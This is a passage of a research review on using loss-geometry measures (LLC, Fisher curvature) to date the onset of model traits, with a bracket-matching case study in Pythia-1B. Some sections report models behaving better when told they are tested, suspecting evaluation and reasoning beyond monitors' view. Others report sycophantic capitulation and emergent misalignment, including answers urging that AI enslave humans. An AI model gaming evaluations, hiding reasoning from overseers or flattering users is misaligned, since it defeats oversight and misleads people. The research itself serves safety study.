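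In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best probe score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, the best score fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly whether a prompt came from a test, their accuracy also fell, from 77% in the smallest to 51% in the largest, where guessing gives 50%.

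The best layer for the probe also changed with model size. It was near the end of the network in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but among the first few layers in those with 14 and 32 billion. Researchers who found a marker in the late layers of a small model could therefore look in the wrong layers of a larger one. Because these comparisons are between finished models, they do not show when any of them acquired the distinction.

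### Self-knowledge or memorized text

Manek checked whether the models had memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, the models did not reproduce the rest, and the benchmark's questions were slightly harder for them to predict than similar ones. This makes verbatim memorization unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a looser familiarity, since their training data may have included a lot of text about how people test AI.

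Researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates situational awareness "weakly implausible" in models released up to mid-2025. The strongest study it reviews found evidence against the ability, and two studies with positive results did not separate self-knowledge from memorization. Stricter scoring would lower the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible".

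Šekrst argues that a model's statement about its inner states counts as evidence only if the statement is about that model and was caused in part by the state it describes. The final version of OLMo 2 1B denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries. These results give good reason for caution about the model's statements about itself, and Šekrst's argument undermines its denials of consciousness as much as its claims.

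Questions about consciousness are a poor test of situational awareness because nobody can check the answers. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) uses questions whose answers researchers can check. Some models contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. Geiping trained models to report, for example, which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts, a random guess is right about once in 256 tries, and the model could not have memorized the answer from any text. The models learned to answer such questions, which shows that a model can learn to report some of its internal states, but not that it knows how its developers train and test it.

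A change in behaviour is better evidence that a model uses what it knows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task in which they could cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, and from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

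These results are very tentative, according to the post, and come from one task. They concern only whether a model responds to being told about a test, not whether it recognizes one unaided. They suggest that this response appeared between two releases, but outside researchers cannot narrow that interval further without public checkpoints from it.

### How often current models suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

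Anthropic measured something closer to models acting on the possibility of a test than merely considering it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audits, and a judge then scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the models' behaviour changed, or by how much.

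The 96% and 43% figures come from tests with different criteria, so the gap between them does not measure how often suspicion leads to action. Both still suggest that behavioural tests of current models would only weakly confirm a geometric signal.

Written reasoning may also become a less reliable record of what models consider. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing might also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Measurements of a network's internals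 would be more valuable in models whose written reasoning is less reliable, but they would also be harder to validate.

### False beliefs

Researchers have followed two traits other than self-knowledge more closely through training: the ability to reason about another person's mistaken belief, and the tendency to give in to a user. These traits can help show what an onset looks like.

In a false-belief task, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. If the first character didn't see the move, a reader who tracks that character's beliefs expects them to look in the old place. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave 192 such passages to checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two locations.

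Neither model size nor the amount of training text was enough alone to improve performance. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance after training on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, but those with 7 and 13 billion parameters did, late in the main stage of pretraining.

The improvement was fragile. On passages in which the character held a false belief, the two larger models beat chance only if the last sentence referred explicitly to what the character "thinks". Without that cue, they did systematically worse than chance. The cue also led the 13-billion-parameter model to attribute false beliefs to characters who had seen the move, and the model's accuracy on those passages dropped suddenly late in pretraining. Part of what it learned may have been that "thinks" signals a mistaken belief. Post-training markedly improved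 its answers on false-belief passages without the cue, which best test reasoning about beliefs.

This leaves several possible dates for the same ability. A geometric marker that appeared late in pretraining would coincide with the first improvement, but perhaps only because the model had learned a verbal cue. One that appeared in post-training would coincide with the better evidence of reasoning. Researchers would therefore have to choose the test before looking at the geometry.

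### Sycophancy and the arrival of instruction data

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Each trial described a moral situation, such as someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong. A simulated user then disagreed without giving a reason, or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The measure of capitulation is

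capitulation = P(verdict flips after disagreement) − P(verdict flips after neutral remark)

In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a later phase of pretraining in which developers added instruction data. Deference, which measures how far the model's second verdict follows the user's stated opinion regardless of its first, rose over the same steps. When the user gave an opinion before the model had given any verdict, deference stayed near its previous level. The new data may therefore have mainly changed how the model handles an ongoing dialogue.

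The timing differed in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated to users at its first available checkpoint and showed no sustained trend through the rest of pretraining. Apertus 8B also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but its capitulation remained low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Including instruction data evidently does not by itself determine when the trait appears.

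The average can also hide changes in which questions a model gives in on, so two models can be equally sycophantic on average and still fail in different situations. In most of the training histories, the pattern of questions a model gave in on kept changing during pretraining. The base model's pattern predicted little of the released model's, which formed mostly in post-training. For the released version of Tülu-3 8B, predicting the pattern from the model's own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for its answers without pressure. Predicting it from a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%.

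### A change of data can imitate a new structure

The jump in OLMo-3 7B is large and happened within a known interval, which makes it useful for testing a geometric marker. However, the data changed in the same interval, which complicates the test because the LLC depends on the data used to compute it.

Suppose 1,000 parameters affect only the loss on dialogues, and that loss depends on each of them independently and quadratically. Adding dialogues to the data then raises the true LLC by 500, even though none of these parameters has changed. Researchers who computed the LLC on the model's current training data would see it jump at the step when dialogues were introduced, whether or not the model's sycophancy had changed.

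They could avoid this by computing every checkpoint's LLC on two fixed data sets, one resembling the old mixture and one the new. A jump in LLC between neighbouring checkpoints on either set would then come from changes in the parameters or noise in the estimate.

That would still not tie the change to sycophancy, because instruction data also teach a model other things, including dialogue format and how to follow commands. A control run could use equally novel dialogues in which the assistant never gives in without a reason. If the LLC jumped as much in the control run but capitulation did not increase, the jump would reflect the introduction of dialogue data. Developers often change the learning rate when they change the data, so both runs should use the same learning-rate schedule.

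Self-knowledge is similarly hard to isolate, because the fine-tuning that made OLMo 2 speak as an AI also taught it to answer questions. A jump in the LLC at that point could reflect either change.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment lets researchers study broadly harmful behaviour from a known starting point. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect.

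Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the effect easier to study. They used other narrow data sets, such as bad medical advice, and obtained misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while 99% of the answers remained coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. It could also come from a very small change, a single rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix:

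W_new = W + B Aᵀ

Here A determines which inputs activate the adapter, and B is the direction the adapter adds to the network's activations. The researchers could follow B directly because there were so few trained parameters. B turned sharply within a short interval of training, near a peak in the gradient norm, which measures the overall steepness of the loss. When they amplified the adapter at each checkpoint, misaligned answers increased rapidly over about the same interval.

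In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) compared the distribution of a model's answers before and after each point in fine-tuning to find where its behaviour changed fastest. They then measured how much of that change was captured by particular qualities, such as alignment or verbosity. They called these qualities order parameters, after the quantities physicists use to describe a phase transition, and had a language model score the answers for each one. Because each score depends only on the answer, the distribution of scores can't differ more between "before" and "after" than the distribution of answers does. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in answers gives the share of the total change that the quality captures.

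Turner and colleagues found that the behavioural transition came later than the peak in the gradient norm. The adapter may have settled on a direction before it was strong enough to change behaviour. Suppose misaligned answers appear once the adapter's strength in the misaligned direction reaches 1. If the adapter settles on that direction at step 200 with a strength of 0.5, then grows by 0.005 per step, behaviour changes at step 300. Doubling the adapter's strength at every checkpoint would reveal the change at step 200, which would explain why amplification brought the behavioural transition and the gradient-norm peak together in the experiment.

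This is the clearest evidence here that an internal change can come before harmful behaviour. It also makes the LLC harder to justify, because training software usually records the gradient norm already, with almost no extra computation. An LLC computed for the adapter alone would be worth having if it gave fewer false alarms than the gradient norm, or if it responded to harmful data but not to harmless data in the same format. Rank-1 adapters are a good place to try this because the random walk would have to vary fewer than 20,000 parameters.

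The transition is also easier to find than most would be, because researchers chose the harmful data, knew when training on it began, and confined the change to one small adapter. In ordinary training, a similar change could be one of many happening at once. Emergent misalignment isn't self-knowledge, and a model can give harmful answers to unrelated questions without pursuing any particular outcome.

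### What the dates allow

How to test a geometric marker depends on how the trait appears. If self-knowledge accumulates gradually, it has no single start date for the marker to match, so a stage boundary near some threshold in a test score would be weak evidence. Researchers could instead compare the whole curves across several training runs to see whether a component's coefficient rises more closely with self-knowledge than with general ability.

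If the trait appears when the data change, developers know when to look without a marker, because they chose the step. To learn what the new data did to the model, they need the fixed data sets and control runs described above.

Experiments on small language models have followed them as they learned to predict ordinary text, so an onset in post-training would fall outside the period covered. OLMo 2 1B has dozens of public pretraining checkpoints, but Šekrst could test only three versions from post-training, so researchers would have to repeat post-training and save many more. They would also have to choose a suitable loss, because preference optimization compares pairs of answers and reinforcement learning uses rewards. An LLC based on next-token loss might not reflect a constraint that these methods impose.

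Existing estimates of when self-knowledge appears are too imprecise to validate a marker. OLMo 2 began to speak as an AI within a 147-fold range of training tokens, and the evidence on test recognition in Olmo 3 comes from four stages per model. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment have much sharper transitions, so they are better first tests of the method, but success on them would not show that it detects self-knowledge. The experiment proposed for susceptibilities would supply a date for self-knowledge by planting documents about the model at a known step.

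## A bracket-matching circuit in a one-billion-parameter model

To test whether loss geometry marks a mechanism in a large language model, researchers need a mechanism they have already located by other means. Nobody has one for self-knowledge, but in November 2026 Ji and colleagues provided one for a much simpler skill, matching brackets, in the public model Pythia-1B. They measured the loss geometry of every component at all 154 released checkpoints and compared it with how much the model's predictions depended on that component. This is the most direct test so far of whether researchers can attribute a change in geometry to a particular structure.

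### The task and its circuit

The model reads strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), and has to predict the right closing bracket wherever one comes next. The main experiments used four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top, removes the top one when a bracket closes, and predicts the partner of the one on top. The stack has an exact state after every symbol, so researchers can check whether the network represents that state and uses it.

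Pythia-1B is mediocre at matching brackets. The finished model ranks the correct closing bracket first 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When the ranking includes only the four closing brackets, it is right 86% of the time. The skill also grew gradually, so the experiment can't show how well geometry detects a sudden onset.

Ji and colleagues used ablation rather than geometry to identify the circuit. They ablated each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP, in each of 16 layers), then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Attention patterns, linear probes and more targeted replacements then helped them assign roles to 26 components.

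| Step | Components | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five later heads | Find the type of the last open bracket |
| 4 | One MLP | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The last three MLPs | Adjust the final prediction, on average against the correct bracket |

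The best evidence for the circuit comes from removing information rather than whole components. The researchers found 24 directions in the network's activations that encode the contents of the stack, and removed only those directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%. Their account is incomplete, because the model retained 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when they kept only the parts of the components' outputs that they could identify.

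Probes alone would have been misleading, because a probe could read the current nesting depth from the network before any training, with an R² of 0.86. The random weights preserved enough information about the input for the probe to count the brackets itself, even though the network had not learned to count them.

The circuit is also less fixed than a list of 26 components suggests. In a version of the task with two bracket types, three heads in the same layer mattered at different times, with one contributing most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and the third at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the model's predictions. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models doing a copying task, and found that changing how common the copied tokens were gave circuits with different structures but the same function. So although the bracket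 circuit is a good reference, researchers could probably have found a different circuit for the same task.

### Curvature and the learning coefficient

Ji and colleagues measured loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the disturbed model. No disturbed model can match the checkpoint's predictions better than the checkpoint does, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss. The loss therefore has no slope at the checkpoint, which could otherwise distort estimates in the middle of training. The drawback is that the measurement shows what the model's current predictions depend on, whether or not they are correct.

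Near a minimum, the loss in most directions is approximately a parabola, ½μw², where w is the distance moved and μ is the curvature. The eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … of the Fisher information matrix are the curvatures along independent directions, and their sum is the Fisher trace. For this loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at the checkpoint.

Like the Hessian, the Fisher matrix therefore can't distinguish a parameter that does nothing from one with loss w⁴, whereas the local learning coefficient (LLC) can.

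If the loss were exactly a sum of parabolas, the LLC estimate for a component would be

estimate = ½ × Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

This formula extends the earlier one for a single parameter, where the loss w² has a curvature of 2. The estimate is roughly proportional to total curvature when the ratio nβ/γ is small, and to the number of constrained directions when it is large. For example, a component with one direction of curvature 100 and a component with 100 directions of curvature 1 both have a Fisher trace of 100. At a ratio of 0.001, their estimates are 0.045 and 0.050, because the formula is then close to half the ratio times the trace. At a ratio of 100, their estimates are 0.5 and 49.5, because each sufficiently curved direction then adds about one half.

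The researchers checked how much of the real estimate this formula leaves out. They kept only disturbances that preserved the model's predictions, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, a change in loss of at most 0.1 nats, a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points, and no large movement of the weights. At a ratio of 10,000, the part the formula leaves out typically made up 0.03% of the estimate. At the final checkpoint, sampled LLC estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the 144 components in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

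This removes much of the practical reason to prefer the LLC to curvature at this scale, though it doesn't refute singular learning theory. Larger disturbances do reveal more. In one MLP, they gave an estimate 44% higher than the parabolas imply, but they often changed the model's predictions by more than the limits allow.

A true learning coefficient should also appear as a plateau, where a further increase in the ratio no longer changes the count. Ji and colleagues found no plateau. From 10,000 to a million, each tenfold increase in the ratio raised the count about fourfold, and beyond a million the count grew even faster. There was no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, which is the situation Vaintrob warned about in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. A component's count can therefore be interpreted only together with the setting that produced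 it.

### A trend that the whole model shares

The main test was whether a component's curvature changes when its causal importance changes. Ji and colleagues measured importance by setting the component's output to zero and seeing how much the model's predictions changed. For each component, they correlated the changes in curvature and importance between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

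The median correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its importance was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. Replacing each component's own importance with the median importance across the whole model gave a correlation of 0.50. Curvature therefore followed the model's general trend about as well as it followed the individual component, which makes the first result weaker evidence that geometry tracks mechanisms than it would otherwise be.

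The table gives the same comparison for the number of constrained directions, at a ratio of a million, and for the curvature of the loss when the component's output is made slightly stronger or weaker.

| Measure | Correlation with own importance | Correlation with model-wide median | Own importance, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
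| Curvature in output strength | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The Fisher trace contains some information about individual components. Pairing a component's trace with the importance of another component chosen at random gave only 0.26, and for 82% of components, the trace matched their own importance better than it matched that of a typical other component. The model-wide median does so well partly because it averages out noise in individual measurements. Still, a jump in one head's trace would be better evidence that the whole model was changing than that the head had acquired a new role.

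Changes elsewhere in the network explain much of the trend. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Later layers accounted for 44% of the changes in a component's trace, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for the rest. Late in training, the trace rose in most components because their inputs had changed, although their own weights would typically have lowered it.

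Curvature in output strength is by far the best measure in the table, but it is almost an ablation. It scales a component's output up or down by a fraction of a percent, whereas ablation scales it to zero. It could be useful for monitoring because it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the output. However, its success is little evidence that a component's role can be inferred from the geometry of its parameters.

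The timing of the checkpoints limits all these results. Only ten of the 148 checkpoints used in the statistics come from the first 2,000 steps. In the version with two bracket types, the R² of a probe for the distance to the last open bracket had already risen from 0.03 to 0.56 by step 2,000, and it ended at 0.68. The correlations therefore mostly describe how components grew and exchanged roles after much of the relevant structure had formed. A detector would have to work during the first 2,000 steps, which these statistics barely cover.

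### Where counting directions fails

The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three measures to the theory's learning coefficient. It is specific to each component, but it tracks changes in importance mainly outside the circuit. Its correlation with those changes was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The gap appears among heads and MLPs separately, so it does not come from a difference between the two kinds of component.

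Ji and colleagues think that circuit components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrained. For example, suppose a component's parameter is 1, the model's output is s times that parameter, and moving the parameter by w raises the loss by ½s²w². Setting the parameter to zero raises the loss by 0.5 nats when s is 1 and by 4.5 nats when s is 3, so the component becomes nine times as important. The learning coefficient stays at 1/2, because it is the same for any s above zero.

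Redundancy among the heads causes a different failure. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, these figures were 1.56 and 1.33. The sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces tracked changes in the sum of their separate effects, measured by how far predictions moved (correlation 0.71), but not changes in their joint effect on the bracket preference (correlation 0.03).

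Curvature can miss a shared role completely. For example, let the output be a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If a moves by u and b by v, the squared error is u²v². This error is zero when only one of them moves, and its curvature at a = b = 1 is zero in every direction. The true learning coefficient of the pair is 1/2, so in this case it detects something that the Fisher matrix cannot.

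Ji and colleagues also varied all eight heads together at three checkpoints. The joint LLC estimate rose from 1.07 at step 8,000 to 1.80 at step 32,000 and 3.90 at the end of training. The effect of removing the group rose from 1.38 to 2.80, then fell to 1.56. Between the last two checkpoints, the estimate more than doubled while the effect of removal fell by nearly half. Three checkpoints are too few for a firm conclusion, however, and the two measurements used different strings.

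They also measured how changing one component's output alters the effect of changing another's. For pairs within the circuit, this measure had a correlation of about 0.15 with the interactions found by ablation, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. These results are evidence of a real but weak relationship.

### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates on synthetic brackets ranked components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. A developer would want to monitor natural text, but for brackets there the correlation was 0.16, and it was slightly negative among heads alone. The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for brackets in natural text.

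The fall in correlation also depends on how the disturbance is scaled. The main experiments disturbed each block of weights in proportion to the typical size of its weights. When Ji and colleagues instead added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, the correlation still fell, from 0.86 on synthetic brackets to 0.56 on natural text. Both values were higher than in the main experiments, and the natural-text value was much higher.

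The choice of units can even reverse the direction of a curve. In most of the analysis, the researchers measured disturbances relative to the size of the weights at the end of training. In these units, the curvature measure for one circuit head fell from 0.045 to 0.023 over the first 8,000 steps. When disturbances were measured relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.002 to 0.016. A true learning coefficient would be the same in both units. Whether an evaluator sees a rise therefore depends on the choice of units, and the theory doesn't determine which units are right for estimates like these.

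Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model, one synthetic task and mostly one batch of strings. They repeated the measurements for 33 components on a second batch and got nearly identical curves, so the weak results are unlikely to be noise from the choice of strings.

### How far the random walk moves

Ji and colleagues computed curvature directly because the usual random walk, SGLD, did not stay close enough to the checkpoint. They tested SGLD with standard settings from *devinterp*, the software library Timaeus maintains for these estimates. They ran two walks in each of 24 conditions, which covered five components and the whole model at four checkpoints.

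Since every step adds noise with variance h to each parameter, the variance after s steps is hs if we ignore the other forces. The typical displacement is then

displacement ≈ √(h × s)

With a step size h of 0.00001 and 160 steps, the predicted displacement is √0.0016, or 0.04. The localizing spring, with a γ of 100, reduces it only to about 0.038. The measured displacement was 2.96 times the typical size of the weights, which implies a typical weight of around 0.013. With a step size of 0.0001, the measured displacement was 6.88 times the typical size.

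None of the walks ended in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. Even with the smaller step size and the lower nβ (636), the typical divergence from the original predictions was 1.56 nats, almost 80 times the limit. A longer walk would not have helped, because a spring of this strength eventually allows a displacement of 1/√γ, or 0.1 per weight.

At every setting, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were also negative. A learning coefficient can't be negative, so these values are meaningless as estimates of λ. The gradient is weak compared with the noise, but it points in a consistent direction, so the walk was in effect training the model on bracket strings. With the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172, which corresponds to a fall in loss of 0.27 nats after dividing by an nβ of 636.

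The negative values are probably less of a problem for other studies than the displacement is. Pythia-1B is far from a minimum on bracket strings because its developers never trained it to complete them, but researchers usually compute LLCs on text similar to the training data. The displacement comes almost entirely from the noise, so it hardly depends on the data.

Tightening the spring enough to keep each weight within about 5% of its typical size takes a γ of around 700,000. With an nβ of 636, the loss then pulls at least as hard as the spring only in directions where the curvature is at least about 1,100. A direction with loss w² would add 0.0009 to the estimate instead of its true coefficient of 1/2. The walk becomes plain random noise around the checkpoint, and the estimate measures the Fisher trace, which researchers can compute without a walk.

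In principle, raising nβ as well would restore the loss's influence. Ji and colleagues tried this with samplers that accept or reject each move. At high nβ, the steepest directions forced the samplers to take tiny steps, and many walks failed the usual convergence checks.

### What a distant walk measures

Before the audit, Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with a much weaker spring and a low nβ of 1.77. The whole-model estimates had a correlation of about −0.99 with the model's loss. The SGLD walks damaged the model so badly that they ended at a loss of roughly 9 to 10 nats on closing brackets, whichever checkpoint they started from. Because the estimate subtracts the checkpoint's loss from this nearly constant number, it rises whenever the checkpoint's loss falls. This explanation fits much less well after step 2,000.

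In the three-million-parameter language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC rose by 57.7 over training, with an nβ of 21.7. If the estimate started at zero or above, the walks around the final checkpoint raised the loss by at least 2.7 nats, more than the loss had fallen since step 900. So those walks did not preserve the model's predictions either. If the walks had always ended at the same loss, the LLC would have risen by 3.9 in stage LM3 and by 8.7 in stage LM4. The measured changes were −1.6 and +8.6. A fixed final loss would therefore produce about the rise seen in LM4, when induction heads formed, but not the falls in LM3 and in the regression network. Parts of the LLC curve may have been close to an inverted loss curve, but the whole curve was not.

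SGLD estimates can carry useful information even when the sampler moves far from the checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, they correlated with the probe for the distance to the last open bracket at 0.46 after adjustment, more strongly than any of the local measurements. But between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02. The estimates followed the skill's slow development but missed its timing, which a detector would need to capture.

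### Samplers the audit did not cover

Researchers who use the standard samplers don't appear to have published a reply. They could fairly object that the audit tested plain SGLD, while several recent studies use a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter. Hitchcock and Hoogland found this variant the most accurate in tests with exact answers, and Elliott and colleagues used it for the mouse. The formula √(hs) doesn't apply directly to the variant, because the variant also changes the amount of noise each parameter receives. But this doesn't show that the variant's walks stay close enough to the checkpoint.

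An earlier study from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), used the adaptive variant on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher LLC estimates were harder to compress. This is good evidence that whole-model estimates are informative at this scale, but it doesn't show whether a single component's coefficient indicates that component's role.

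They also argue that degeneracy, rather than curvature, is the main influence on how far a model can be compressed. This need not contradict Ji and colleagues' finding that curvature explained nearly everything they measured at finite settings, because the theorem behind the argument describes the limit of unlimited data, where curvature affects only a constant. Repeating the audit with the adaptive sampler on ordinary text would be more informative than further argument, and would require recording only two more numbers for each walk: how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed.

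## Reliability of the estimates in larger models

The standard random walk strayed so far from Pythia-1B's checkpoints that its estimates could not be true local learning coefficients (LLCs). How much this matters depends on what the estimates are for. A researcher who wants to know how many parameters a model effectively uses needs an accurate LLC. One who is following a training run only needs estimates that put the checkpoints in the right order. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may need neither, as long as the measurements lead to a change that works.

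### Accuracy in networks with a known answer

Deep linear networks are the only large networks whose true LLC, λ, researchers can calculate. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, and many sets of matrices have the same product. Suppose a network has two layers, each a 2-by-2 matrix, and should always output zero. If the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, changing any of the first matrix's four entries changes the output, while changing the second matrix has no effect, so λ is 2. If both matrices are zero, λ is only 1.5, because at some nearby solutions the loss depends on just three independent directions.

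Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at random solutions, but their formula gave only the lowest LLC of any solution, so they compared their estimates with that. They expected the two to be close but could not be certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland compare each estimate with the exact value. They start with matrices of zeros and ones, for which newer theorems give the LLC from the ranks of the matrices and their products. They then transform the weights with random invertible matrices, which leaves the LLC unchanged.

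Five samplers were tested on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each walk took 50,000 steps, and the loss was averaged over the last tenth. Every sampler had an average error of about zero at some step size, but at those step sizes a significant share of the plain SGLD walks broke down. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, did best. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. Their lead was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million.

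Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are obvious. If the step size is too large, it returns either estimates far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters or no number. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no clear warning.

The errors also depend on how degenerate the solution is. In networks small enough to calculate the LLC of any solution, SGLD's estimates were accurate at ordinary solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at ordinary solutions, and nobody has explained why. Either error widens the estimated gap between ordinary and highly degenerate solutions, so the estimated LLC could fall more during training than the true LLC does.

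Linear networks probably make the method look better than it is. In these networks, the LLC is always half the number of constrained directions at some nearby solution, but in general it can be lower. For example, the loss w⁴ constrains one direction but has an LLC of 1/4, and the benchmark includes no cases like this. The benchmark also starts every walk at an exact minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one.

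The sampler settings also differ. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for a quadratic valley with the settings of three studies. The true coefficient is 1/2 in each case.

| Study | nβ | Localization strength γ | Estimate for loss w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock and Hoogland, linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia | 30 | 300 | 0.083 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 50,000 | 0.006 |

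The benchmark shows that good samplers can recover the LLC under favourable conditions, but researchers have not been able to use such settings on large language models. Urdshals and colleagues say that the theoretically recommended temperature does not give stable estimates in these models.

Existing theory does not establish that the estimates are reliable in larger models. The standard proofs that these samplers converge assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that and the proofs do not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why the samplers work locally at all.

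### Correcting for minibatch noise

The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which causes trouble when the checkpoint is not a minimum. An alternative uses how much the loss varies during the walk. Near a minimum, the excess loss has a variance of λ/(nβ)², so

λ ≈ (nβ)² × (variance of L over the local posterior)

This formula needs no reference loss. But researchers measure the loss on small random batches, and differences between batches add to the variance. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) measures this noise by evaluating several independent batches at the same parameter setting, then subtracts it.

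The noise can be far larger than the signal. In one simulation, nβ was 10,000, the loss on a single batch had a standard deviation of 0.002, and each measurement averaged 64 batches. The noise then adds 10,000² × 0.002² / 64 = 6.25 to an estimate that should be about 0.5. For the loss w², the uncorrected estimate was 6.8 and the corrected estimate was 0.58.

Cai also followed five small networks as they learned to recognize handwritten digits. The table gives average estimates after 1, 40 and 100 passes through the data.

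| Passes | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected | Usual estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | −3,161 |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 253 |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 373 |

At 40 passes, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Removing it changed the later trend from a fall to a rise in all five networks.

Most of the LLC studies use the usual estimator, in which batch noise adds scatter but should average out. However, when Cai used the lowest loss on the walk as the reference loss, instead of the checkpoint's loss, the late rise in the LLC became a fall. If an evaluator sees the LLC rise late in training, the rise might therefore be an effect of the reference loss.

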